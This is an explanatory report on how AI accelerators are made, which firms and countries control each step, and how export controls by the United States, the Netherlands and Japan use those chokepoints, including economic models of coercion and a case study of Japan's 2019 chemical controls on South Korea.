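# Control of AI chip supply through equipment and component chokepoints

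## How an AI chip is made and who supplies each step

An AI accelerator is a chip module for training or running AI models. It joins one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, to stacks of fast memory. Large data centres install tens of thousands of these modules. Few companies can make the parts, and even fewer can build the machines that make them. Most of those machine builders are based in the United States, the Netherlands or Japan.

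Governments use that dependence to decide who may have advanced AI chips. A state that hosts an essential supplier can require a licence for each export and refuse to grant it, both for finished accelerators and for the machines, memory and components needed to make them. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan apply such controls mainly to China. The controls depend on chokepoints, which are steps in the supply chain that one supplier, or a few allied ones, can close and that a buyer cannot bypass within a useful time.

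The contest is over compute, the computing power available for AI. A developer with more compute can train stronger models and run them for more users. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a briefing from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists software engineering and cyber warfare among the uses at stake. According to Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economist's survey of concentration along the AI supply chain, training compute has doubled roughly every six months over the deep-learning era, so a country whose supply stops growing falls behind quickly. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, argues that control over supply bottlenecks can give states power that does not come directly from military superiority. Compute is not the only factor, since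 Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's sample for 2025, compared with 68 from American ones, despite having far fewer advanced chips. But the number of releases doesn't show how strong each model is or how many people it can serve, both of which depend heavily on chips.

### From design to patterned wafer

Production starts with engineers describing what the circuit should do, which design software turns into a file containing the layout of billions of transistors and the wiring between them. Three firms hold 74 per cent of the design-software market: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, which belongs to a German group. Nvidia, an American company that owns no chip factory, designs most accelerators. It had about 86 per cent of the market in 2025, according to the analyst estimate that Akimitsu uses. The research firm Gartner (2026) ranked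 it the largest chip company of any kind that year, with revenue of $125.7 billion. Once a design is finished, a mask maker writes each layer of the layout onto a photomask, a transparent plate that carries the pattern.

The factory, or fab, starts with a blank wafer, a thin disk of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. Five companies, led by Japan's Shin-Etsu and Sumco, supply 90 per cent of the world's wafers. An advanced chip goes through hundreds of steps on dozens of different machines, and most of these steps belong to a cycle that the fab repeats for each layer. A deposition machine lays down a thin film of metal or insulator. Another machine coats the film with resist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine prints the pattern into the resist, a developer washes part of the resist away, and an etching machine removes the film that the resist no longer covers. According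 to IAPS, the machines account for 70 to 80 per cent of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab.

Lithography sets the limit on how fine the pattern can be. A machine called a scanner shines light through the photomask and shrinks the image onto the wafer, one small rectangle at a time. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a 2023 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), ranks five types of scanner. The oldest, i-line, was already common by the mid-1980s. Krypton fluoride machines followed in the late 1980s and dry argon fluoride machines in the late 1990s. Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet), which dates from the mid-2000s, uses the same 193-nanometre light as the dry argon fluoride machines but puts water between the lens and the wafer, so that light can arrive at steeper angles and resolve finer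 detail. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) uses 13.5-nanometre light. Air and glass absorb light of that wavelength, so an EUV machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. The most expensive EUV model costs nearly $400 million.

Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* puts ASML's share of all lithography at about 83 per cent and its 2025 shipments at 48 EUV and 131 immersion machines. Nikon and Canon of Japan supply nearly all the rest, and of the two only Nikon makes immersion machines. Immersion is the older technology, but it still prints most of the layers on every advanced chip.

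A generation of chip manufacturing is called a node and has a name such as "7 nm" or "3 nm". The number once corresponded to a real length on the chip, but it is now just a label, and a 3 nm chip may have no part that measures three nanometres. A lower number still means more transistors in the same area and less electricity per calculation, so accelerator designers want the newest node they can get.

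Two American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research, lead in deposition and etching equipment, according to Yole Group's *Market Monitor*. Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with both. Envalith, an investor research service, reports that Tokyo Electron had 23 per cent of the dry etching market in 2025 and 91 per cent of the market for machines that coat wafers with resist and later develop it. The latter share is larger than ASML's share of lithography as a whole, though it receives far less attention.

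Between these steps the fab must check its work, because a fault in an early layer ruins everything printed on top of it. KLA, another American company, leads in machines that detect defects and measure the pattern. 24/7 Wall St.'s *KLA Is Gaining Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs* (2026) puts KLA's share of that market at 73.8 per cent in 2025, compared with 9.8 per cent for the runner-up, Applied Materials. The Henry Fund (2026), an investment fund at the University of Iowa, estimates KLA's share at about 60 per cent. The two sources probably define the market differently, but the Henry Fund also sees no credible rival of KLA's size.

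Inspection protects yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 60 dies of the largest size a scanner can print in one exposure, and accelerator dies are close to that size. If 80 per cent of them work, the fab gets 48 chips from the wafer, but at 30 per cent it gets only 18 from the same materials and machine time.

These toolmakers form a fairly small industry. The trade association SEMI (2026) put fab equipment sales at $116.9 billion in 2025, less than Nvidia's revenue alone, and forecasts $143.9 billion for 2026. *Applied Materials Faces Market Share Test as Global Chip Equipment Spending Surges* (Castellano, 2026) gives ASML 23.0 per cent of the 2025 total, Applied Materials 17.9, Lam Research 11.2 and KLA 8.2. The five largest toolmakers took about $83.2 billion, or 71 per cent, which leaves roughly 11 per cent for the fifth, Tokyo Electron.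 TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* lists the same five as the largest suppliers in a somewhat wider market.

Nvidia and most other designers send their layouts to a foundry, a company that runs fabs for customers. TSMC of Taiwan dominates this business. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* puts its share of the foundry market at 75 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6 per cent for Samsung of South Korea and 5 per cent for SMIC of China. TrendForce put TSMC's share at 72.5 per cent in the second quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), within a point of Counterpoint's figure for that quarter. TSMC's share is smaller if the market also includes companies that manufacture their own non-memory chips. On that definition, Zeng (2026), in the research firm IDC's *Foundry 2.0*, expects it to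 reach 44 per cent in 2026.

Accelerators need leading-edge production, and neither count is a good guide to that. Akimitsu places 92 per cent of leading-edge logic production in Taiwan, but the figure comes from research published in 2021 and may now be too high. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was due in the third. Launching before TSMC has not yet won Samsung much business, and Counterpoint still names better yield on Samsung's 2 nm process as the key to new orders.

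### Memory, packaging and the server

A logic die can calculate faster than ordinary memory can deliver data to it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) narrows the gap by stacking dies of DRAM, the short-term memory used in computers and phones, and placing them right beside the logic die, with thousands of connections between them. Three companies make essentially all HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix of South Korea at 50 per cent of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung, also of South Korea, at 33 and Micron of the United States at 18 (the sum exceeds 100 because of rounding). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64 per cent and Samsung 15, so the ranking of the three can change quickly even when no other company enters the market.

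Advanced packaging combines finished logic dies and memory stacks into a single accelerator module by mounting them side by side on a base layer dense with fine wiring. TSMC's version, CoWoS, is the standard for AI chips, and TSMC does about 90 per cent of this kind of packaging for current accelerators. Zeng reports a capacity target of 125,000 wafers a month for CoWoS, compared with 165,000 for all of TSMC's 3 nm production.

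The last step is assembly. Contract manufacturers, most of them Taiwanese, mount the modules on circuit boards with ordinary processors, networking hardware and cooling, then build the boards into racks for data centres. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron are among the largest. The work requires scale and good engineering, but it does not depend on any machine that only one company can supply.

| Step | Leading suppliers | Country | Share | Source |
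|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | US, US, Germany (parent group) | 74% together, 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia | US | 86%, 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Blank wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco and three others | Japan (the two leaders) | 90% together, 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Resist coating and developing | Tokyo Electron | Japan | 91%, 2025 | Envalith |
| Lithography, all types | ASML; Nikon and Canon | Netherlands; Japan | ASML about 83% | Tom's Hardware |
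| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | 100% | Tom's Hardware |
| Deposition and etching | Applied Materials, Lam Research | US | 17.9% and 11.2% of all fab equipment, 2025 | Castellano |
| Dry etching | Tokyo Electron, beside the two above | Japan | 23%, 2025 | Envalith |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA | US | 73.8%, 2025 | 24/7 Wall St. |
| Foundry production, all nodes | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC | Taiwan, South Korea, China | 75%, 6%, 5%, Q3 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
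| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, South Korea, US | 50%, 33%, 18%, Q2 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | 90%, 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan | Several large firms, none indispensable | |

China appears only once in the table, but it has a company for most of the main products. Huawei designs accelerators and phones, and SMIC manufactures the chips for both, according to hi-tech.ua's *Chipmakers are earning more and more*. CXMT makes DRAM and held 9 per cent of that market in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Its share had risen from 4 to 10 per cent in the year to the second quarter, but it has no visible share of HBM. YMTC makes NAND flash, the long-term memory in storage drives. In the third quarter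 it ranked third in the world by bits shipped, with 16 per cent, and fifth by revenue, with 13 per cent, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：长江存储 NAND 闪存比特出货量位居第三，同比增长约 50%* (2026). These companies' fabs run largely on foreign machines. IAPS judges that Chinese toolmakers have caught up only in simpler work such as packaging and testing, and that China still relies on stockpiled imports for lithography.

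### Withholding chips and withholding machines

A government that wants to hold back another country's compute can refuse to sell it accelerators, or refuse to sell it the means of making them. The two measures act on different terms of a simple sum:

*stock next year = stock this year − chips retired + chips imported + chips made at home*

Refusing finished chips acts on imports. The effect comes at once, because every shipment that does not arrive is compute the country does not have now. Refusing machines acts on the last term, which is itself a product:

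*chips made at home = wafers processed × dies per wafer × yield*

Each machine can handle only so many wafers an hour, so the number of machines in a country's fabs limits how many wafers it can process. Poorer machines also lower the yield and keep the fab at an older node, where each chip has less computing power. Restricting access to these machines limits what the country can add each year, but doesn't take away the chips and machines it already has. The limit tightens slowly, as demand grows and existing machines wear out.

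China still makes few AI chips of its own. IAPS expects its output in 2026 to be 1–2 per cent of that of US companies, which make most of theirs at TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. If so, imports equal to 3 per cent of the US companies' output would bring China more AI chips than all its own fabs. In the short run, the control on finished chips therefore matters more than the control on chipmaking machines. The control on machines determines whether that stays true, since a country with enough good machines could make its own chips and would have little need to import them.

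Controls on chips and controls on machines also differ in what an enforcement agency has to watch. Factories ship millions of accelerators, which are small enough to carry in a suitcase. ASML shipped 179 EUV and immersion machines in 2025, all far too large to move that way. But controls on machines are much less precise. CSIS separates equipment used only in advanced production from a longer list of equipment used for both old and new nodes, and an immersion scanner that could print accelerators can also print chips for phones or cars. Refusing to sell the scanner blocks all of these uses, so a government that controls machines has to decide how much ordinary chipmaking it is willing to block to restrict AI chips.

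## What makes a supplier a chokepoint

The idea that trade can give one state power over another has its modern source in the economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which studied how Nazi Germany arranged its trade with smaller neighbours between the wars to gain leverage over them. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) sums up his argument that voluntary trade benefits both sides, but not always equally, and that the side that would lose more if it stopped is open to pressure.

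Hirschman looked mainly at trade between pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, looked at whole networks, many of which run through a few central nodes. A state with legal authority over such a node can gather information from what passes through it or deny adversaries access to it. They call this denial the chokepoint effect. They tested the idea on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

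Competition economists have a related concept called foreclosure, which Akimitsu takes from work by Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole. In foreclosure, a company that controls a bottleneck input denies it to rivals further down the supply chain because it expects to earn more in the market where they compete. By contrast, when a government makes a toolmaker refuse a customer, the toolmaker loses the sale and may get nothing in return.

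### How much a refusal hurts

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, turned these ideas into a formal model. Its central actor is a hegemon, a country whose companies supply many foreign firms and governments that it cannot command. In each period buyers order inputs and suppliers deliver them. A buyer can then cheat its supplier, whose remedy is to refuse all later orders. The hegemon can organise many suppliers to punish together, so a buyer that cheats one of them loses the others too. This makes trade safer and more valuable, and the hegemon asks for something in return. The target agrees only if

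*value of accepting the hegemon's terms ≥ value of refusing them*

The gap between the two values limits what the hegemon can demand. The model assumes that everyone has full information and foresees the consequences correctly. Under these assumptions, the hegemon does best by combining as many relationships as it can into one threat. The most useful inputs for such a threat are widely used, add a lot of value for the buyer and have poor substitutes.

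In that model the target normally complies and trade goes on. Controls on chipmaking machines aim mainly at denial, so the refusal is not a threat held in reserve. It happens every year, and what counts is the damage once supply has stopped. In *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (2025), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger calculate that damage for a small country that buys inputs at world prices and combines them into a final product:

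*loss = β × 1/(σ − 1) × ln(1/(1 − Ω))*

Here Ω is the share of the country's spending that goes on inputs the hegemon can cut off. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily producers can replace one input with another, and β, a number between 0 and 1, describes returns to scale. The loss is the fall in the logarithm of consumption. Suppose that β is 0.8 and the hegemon controls inputs worth 10 per cent of spending. Consumption then falls by about 1.7 per cent if σ is 6, and by about 15.5 per cent if σ is 1.5. If σ is 1 or less, losing any single input stops production. In the paper's example, withholding ASML's machines from China is powerful only to the extent that China cannot buy or build close substitutes.

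Power also rises faster than market share. According to Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, a hegemon that withholds a share ω of a group of foreign inputs raises the effective price of the whole group by a factor of

*(1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1))*

With a σ of 2, control of 85 per cent of supply raises the price by a factor of 6.7, and control of 95 per cent raises it by a factor of 20. With a σ of 6, the value Clayton and colleagues use for goods, the factors are only about 1.5 and 1.8. They conclude that an alternative supplier with even 10 per cent of a market lets a medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure. Their example is Russia, which blunted the financial sanctions of 2022 by developing its own payment system and connecting to Chinese ones after 2014.

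That rule of thumb needs care when the target is China, because a tenth of world supply may cover a medium-sized country's needs and still fall far short of Chinese fabs' demand. The alternative also has to do the same job. A scanner that cannot print the required pattern is not a substitute, whatever its market share. But for chips as well, one supplier outside the control can weaken it out of proportion to its sales.

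### Measuring concentration

Hirschman also devised an index to measure how far a country's trade depended on a few partners. Economists now know it as the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) and mostly use it for companies. It adds up the squares of the market shares, in per cent:

*HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²*

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. US competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

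Akimitsu calculates the index for several steps in the AI supply chain. In advanced packaging, TSMC's 90 per cent share gives 90², or 8,100. This leaves out the small firms that make up the rest, but even a single rival with the other 10 per cent would add only 100 points. For HBM, the index is 4,174, based on 2025 data. The largest supplier's share of about 57 per cent contributes 3,249 points, and the other two suppliers' shares, about 22 and 21 per cent, add 925. The packaging market is as concentrated as one with 1.2 equal firms, and the HBM market as one with 2.4. Counterpoint's shares for the second quarter of 2026 give a lower HBM index of about 3,900, because SK Hynix has lost market share to Samsung.

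A high concentration score does not prove that a supplier has power over its customers. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro, who warns that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power. One firm may hold most of a market because it is more efficient, and it may be unable to raise its price if others can enter easily or if its customers are powerful. Akimitsu also cites Steven Berry and colleagues, who object to inferring market power directly from a concentration score and call for close study of each industry.

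The result also depends on how the analyst defines the market. Castellano's 2025 shares for the five largest toolmakers give fab equipment as a whole an index of about 1,160. By the US standard that market is not highly concentrated, although it includes EUV lithography, where ASML's monopoly gives an index of 10,000. A fab can't replace a scanner with an etching machine, so the broad figure is of little use for deciding what to control. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their estimates of national power, which group all goods with every service except finance.

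Akimitsu answers these objections by arguing that packaging, EUV and HBM are each a single step that users cannot replace with an alternative, so a high index reflects a real bottleneck. That may well be right today, but it is an engineering judgement that the index cannot confirm. Market shares show who supplies a product now, but not how long another company would need to learn to make it.

The index can also understate a government's power when it treats companies from allied countries as independent. A Chinese buyer that SK Hynix turns away could in principle go to Samsung or Micron. If the South Korean and US governments both refuse licences, the three firms are effectively one supplier to that buyer. Calculated by country, with 2026 shares of 83 per cent for South Korea and 18 per cent for the United States, the index is about 7,200. For a government planning a control, the number of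 states that must agree often matters more than the number of companies.

### Higher prices and lost supply

A dominant supplier could exploit its position by charging more or by refusing to sell. For many inputs to a chip, refusal is by far the greater danger, and a simple formula from Akimitsu shows why. Let C be the cost of making one unit of a product, p the price of an input and x the quantity of that input in each unit. The input's share of the cost is then

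*θ = p × x / C*

The elasticity of unit cost with respect to the input's price is the percentage change in C when p rises by 1 per cent. It equals the input's share of cost:

*∂ ln C / ∂ ln p = θ*

Suppose an accelerator module costs $10,000 to make, and $10 of that pays for a special chemical, so θ, the chemical's share of the cost, is 0.1 per cent. If the chemical's price rises tenfold and the manufacturer uses the same quantity, the module costs $10,090, an increase of 0.9 per cent. If it uses less, the increase is smaller. The manufacturer would hardly notice either way. But if the supplier refuses to sell and nobody else makes the chemical, the manufacturer can't make any modules, however much it is willing to pay.

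The same example shows how much a country's loss in the formula depends on substitution. An input worth 0.1 per cent of spending, with a β of 0.8 and a σ of 6, would cost the country less than 0.02 per cent of consumption. An input with such a small share of spending becomes a serious vulnerability only when almost nothing can replace it. As evidence, Akimitsu cites a study by Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat of companies whose suppliers had suffered natural disasters. The companies' losses were large, and they fell mostly where the lost input was specific and hard to replace.

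A chokepoint gets its force mainly from the threat of lost supply, and only secondarily from higher prices. Machines make up most of the cost of a new fab, so doubling all machine prices would raise that cost by 70 to 80 per cent. Some buyers would give up at that price, but a state that regards chips as a matter of national security might pay it and get its fab. Licensing can stop delivery, which makes it a better way to deny supply than an export tax.

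### Conditions for an effective control

Market share is thus only the start. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, has its own legal test for a chokepoint. In economic terms, whether a control on a supplier limits what the buyer can do depends on five conditions:

1. The buyer has no substitute within a useful time. A rival's product, a domestic one or a different process can all serve as substitutes. What counts as useful depends on the pace of the field: if training compute doubles every six months, a delay of two years covers four doublings, even if the buyer succeeds in the end.
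2. All capable suppliers refuse together. This includes suppliers in countries with no quarrel with the buyer.
3. The buyer needs a continuing flow. A fab uses up chemicals every day, while a scanner that has arrived can go on printing wafers for years.
4. The controlling governments can detect leakage. Goods may reach the buyer through a third country, a shell company or a false description, and a government that does not see this cannot stop it.
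5. The controlling side will bear the cost. Its companies lose sales, perhaps permanently, and the target may retaliate. Clayton and colleagues point out that a threat to stop selling is hard to believe if the seller would then struggle to find other customers.

These are all matters of degree. A control can be worth having even if it only delays the buyer by some years and lets a little through, as long as the governments behind it know what they gain and what they give up.

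### Japan's controls on South Korea in 2019

An earlier dispute in the same industry shows these conditions in practice. On 1 July 2019 Japan announced stricter export procedures, effective 4 July, for three chemicals it sold to South Korea, according to the accounting firm EY (2019). The chemicals were hydrogen fluoride, which etches circuits and cleans wafers; photoresist, the resist used in lithography; and fluorinated polyimide, which goes into flexible displays.

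Japan's trade ministry said it had found inappropriate handling of such goods in South Korea. Makioka and Zhang (2024) note in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* that the press mostly described the measure as retaliation. In 2018, South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered Japanese companies to pay compensation for forced labour during the Second World War.

Japan still allowed the exports, but its companies could no longer ship many orders under one bulk licence. They had to apply separately for each contract and give details of the product and its end user, and the ministry could refuse. In August Japan also removed South Korea from its list of preferred destinations.

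Japan's share of supply made South Korea look very exposed. CGTN's *What materials Tokyo put on export restriction list to S. Korea?* (2019) reported that Japan supplied 94 per cent of South Korea's imports of fluorinated polyimide, 92 per cent of its resist imports and 44 per cent of its hydrogen fluoride imports in the first five months of 2019. The Japan Times (2019) reported that three Japanese companies, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical, held about 90 per cent of the market for resist used with EUV machines.

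Makioka and Zhang used monthly trade data from January 2018 to May 2021 to estimate the effect of the controls. They compared Japan's exports of each chemical to South Korea with its exports to other countries and with its exports of similar products. To check that the result was not due to chance, they repeated the calculation 1,000 times with products and destinations that the controls did not affect.

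| Chemical | Japan's share of Korean imports, January–May 2019, from CGTN | Japan's share of the wider customs category, 2018, from Makioka and Zhang | Effect on Japan's exports to South Korea, from Makioka and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 44% | 32% | Down 96.8% in the third quarter of 2019 |
| Photoresist | 92% | 88% | Little change in the category as a whole |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 94% | 21% | No noticeable change |

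The gap between 94 and 21 per cent for polyimide is another example of the boundary problem. The customs category includes many products that Japan did not restrict, and a buyer may have several suppliers for the category but only one for the grade it needs. The same problem limits the trade evidence, because the restricted types of photoresist, mainly the EUV type, made up less than 1 per cent of their category by quantity. Even a complete halt in those shipments could have gone unnoticed in the total.

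Hydrogen fluoride is the clearest case, and substitution worked there. Japan's sales to South Korea were still low in 2021, but South Korea's total imports of the chemical had hardly changed. Shipments from the United States and Taiwan rose after July 2019, but both had begun to rise earlier, so the controls may not explain the whole increase. Korean suppliers also filled part of the gap. A year after the controls began, The Asia Business Daily's *No Major Damage Reported... Ultimately, Both Countries Lose the Game* reported that two of them, Soulbrain and Ram Technology, had succeeded in making the chemical domestically. It also reported that monthly imports from Japan had fallen 87.1 per cent, from $5.29 million to $680,000.

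*Firm Responses to Export Controls* (Baek, Hayakawa and Park, 2026) examined Korean listed companies that were capable of making the restricted materials. The companies added production capacity and sold more, but did not raise their spending on research and development. Government subsidies for local production went together with higher profits, but the paper did not find that they led to more research. A country that already has the necessary skills can replace a chemical by building plants, but one without them has to do the research first, and the Korean case shows little about how long that takes.

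Replacing Japanese suppliers did not always make South Korea less dependent. ETNews, a Korean technology newspaper, reported that chipmakers had turned to suppliers from China, the world's largest producer of the raw forms of hydrogen fluoride. Japan imports and refines these raw materials. The newspaper therefore saw China as potentially the greater threat to the Korean industry.

Korean chip production did not collapse. Makioka and Zhang found that South Korea exported fewer chips in the last quarter of 2019, but they regard the evidence as inconclusive because demand for memory chips was weak at the time. In another version of the study, they report that domestic production by Korean firms increased after the controls. They also found that imports of chipmaking machines fell abruptly in the third quarter of 2019, by an estimated 98.6 per cent from the Netherlands and 97.4 per cent from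 Germany. The fall was brief, and they suggest that Korean fabs may have postponed deliveries until they were sure of their chemical supply. The weak memory market could also have contributed.

By the five conditions, Japan's position was weak from the start. It acted alone, while the United States, Taiwan, China and Belgium kept selling. Substitutes for hydrogen fluoride were available within months. The need for continuing supply did favour Japan, since a fab cannot run for long on the chemicals in its warehouse, and imports of photoresist jumped in July 2019, apparently because Korean buyers were rushing to stock up. Detecting leakage mattered little because buyers could still get Japanese chemicals legally with a licence. The controls cost Japanese suppliers much of their Korean business for at least two years, although Japan's total exports of hydrogen fluoride did not fall by a statistically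 significant amount when the controls began.

In December 2019, Japan began to ease its restrictions by again allowing three-year bulk licences for some photoresist sales (Shilov, 2019, *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*). Hydrogen fluoride and polyimide stayed under the stricter procedure. Japan lifted the remaining restrictions in March 2023. Relations between the two countries began to improve markedly that year, according to *The China factor in Japan and South Korea's rapprochement*, a paper from the University of Technology Sydney.

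Japan kept granting licences, so nobody learned what a complete halt in EUV resist exports would have done. South Korea had fewer alternatives for EUV resist than for any other product, yet another source appeared at once. Makioka and Zhang estimate that the value of photoresist imports from Belgium rose more than tenfold in the third quarter of 2019. Most of the increase came from a higher price per kilogram, which suggests that Korean buyers had switched to the expensive EUV type. Press reports identified the source as a joint venture between the Belgian research centre IMEC and JSR, one of the three Japanese companies that dominated the market. Japan's control applied to goods leaving Japan, so to close the Belgian route Japan would have needed Belgium's cooperation or a legal claim over what a Japanese company's joint venture made abroad.

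## How governments extend control to machines made abroad

Lithography scanners come from the Netherlands and Japan, so the United States has the same problem controlling them that Japan had with EUV resist in 2019. It can persuade those governments to adopt controls like its own, or it can claim that American law covers a foreign machine because the machine contains American parts or relies on American technology. Since 2019 it has done both, often using the legal claim as a threat to persuade those governments.

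### Items, buyers, uses and countries

The Commerce Department runs most US export controls through the Export Administration Regulations. Goods covered by these regulations remain covered after they leave the United States, so a Dutch company may need an American licence to send an American part on to China. The licence requirement depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use.

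Item lists use technical thresholds to define which machines are controlled. EUV machines are covered based on the wavelength of their light, and immersion scanners mainly based on overlay, which is how accurately a printed pattern lines up with the patterns already on the wafer. Many entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on common lists. Its members decide by consensus and include Russia, so the group can't easily add a control aimed at China. Manufacturers can also see from a threshold which machines they may still sell. In 2023 the Netherlands set its limit for immersion scanners at an overlay of 1.5 nanometres, which left out ASML's slightly less accurate NXT:1980i.

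The Entity List names organisations to which exports need a licence. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* dates Huawei's listing to 2019, SMIC's to 2020 and YMTC's to 2022. A listing can still leave many exports possible. For SMIC, the United States applied a presumption of denial only to items needed specifically for chips at 10 nm and below. Under that presumption, officials refuse a licence unless there is a special reason to approve it. They considered other applications case by case. As Tom's Hardware explained when the MATCH Act came before Congress in spring 2026, officials also had to assess each subsidiary or affiliate separately, so a newly founded company could buy equipment before they listed it.

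End-use rules restrict exports according to what the recipient will make. Since October 2022, an exporter has needed a licence for any item under the US regulations that it knows will go to a Chinese fab making logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, or memory beyond set limits. But the same scanner can print both older and advanced chips. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports US lawmakers' concern that Chinese companies buy equipment for older plants and later move it to advanced ones. The exporter may not have known about the plan, and nobody may be checking by the time the equipment is moved.

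Countrywide controls avoid that problem by requiring a licence for every buyer in a country, so officials no longer have to work out who owns a plant or what it will produce in three years. But they also block machines that make chips for cars and household goods. Even countrywide controls cover only goods over which the government imposing them has legal authority.

### American claims on one Dutch scanner

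Suppose ASML assembles an NXT:1980i scanner in Veldhoven, the Netherlands, to sell to a Chinese fab. The scanner's laser light source comes from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013. The light source on its own is an American product, so US rules apply if ASML ships one to China as a spare part. Once ASML has built it into the scanner, it is part of a Dutch product, and the United States needs another legal basis to control the sale.

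The *de minimis* rule provides one. It brings a foreign product under US law if enough of its value is American:

*US share = value of controlled US parts ÷ price of the finished product*

For sales to China the threshold is normally 25 per cent. Only "controlled" parts count, meaning those that would need a licence if shipped to China separately. Suppose the scanner costs $70 million and contains a $6 million light source and $4 million of other controlled US parts. The controlled US share is about 14 per cent, so the rule does not cover the scanner. The rule would cover it only if those parts were worth more than $17.5 million. A toolmaker close to the limit can stay under it by replacing American parts with non-American ones.

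In October 2023 the United States lowered the threshold to zero for this class of scanner when the machines were going to advanced Chinese fabs, so a single controlled American part was enough to bring a machine under US export rules. The rule exempted countries that put the machine on their own control list. Less than a year later, in September 2024, this led the Netherlands to add the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i to its list, which moved decisions on those sales from Washington to The Hague.

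The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) can apply to a product made abroad even if it contains no American parts. It covers products made directly from specified US technology or software, or made in a plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of US technology. Each version the Commerce Department has issued covers only certain products, destinations or buyers. The principle could extend to any product made anywhere with American technology, software or equipment, which is how CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes such rules in an explainer on the MATCH Act. The best-known version, from 2020, applied to chips made for Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei even though TSMC makes its chips in Taiwan.

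A December 2024 version of the rule covers chipmaking machines. It can cover a listed machine because the machine contains a chip made with American equipment. The NXT:1980i scanner contains many such chips. A single chip from a Taiwanese fab that deposits metal films with an Applied Materials machine would be enough to meet this condition, and almost anything with electronics would meet it too. However, the Commerce Department exempted shipments from about thirty countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, so the rule does not apply to a scanner shipped from Veldhoven.

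The United States could also let Cymer ship the light source from San Diego to the Netherlands only on condition that the finished scanner does not go to certain Chinese fabs. This would control the use of an American part, so the United States would not need to claim jurisdiction over the Dutch machine.

US export controls also apply to people. Since October 2022, American citizens, permanent residents and companies have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even when they handle no American goods. Within days, ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. Its Dutch engineers could continue, and in October 2023 the United States exempted individual Americans who work for companies based in close allies. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA may not service machines in advanced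 Chinese fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still may.

American officials can't use these claims to physically stop a shipment in the Netherlands, but a company that ignores them risks fines and the loss of American parts. That threat works on ASML because it can't build its scanners without Cymer. American chipmakers also can't equip an advanced fab without ASML, so the US government would soon hurt its own industry if it cut ASML off.

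### From the EUV refusal to the rules of 2024

The controls began with a Dutch decision under American pressure. In 2019 the Dutch government stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Its existing licensing powers allowed this, so the United States didn't have to claim jurisdiction over the machine.

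On 7 October 2022 the United States went much further on its own, restricting advanced AI chips, the machines to make them and the work of Americans in Chinese fabs. American toolmakers had to give up business that ASML and Tokyo Electron could still do, so the administration urgently needed the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar controls. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published a text, so analysts had to infer its content from what each country did next.

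Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023. The Dutch list, which included ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion scanners, took effect on 1 September, almost eleven months after the American rules. Chinese fabs used that time to buy machines. Neither list singled out China, and Japan's trade minister said his country's measures were not aimed at any particular country. Differences in scope remained, and neither government barred its companies from servicing machines already in China.

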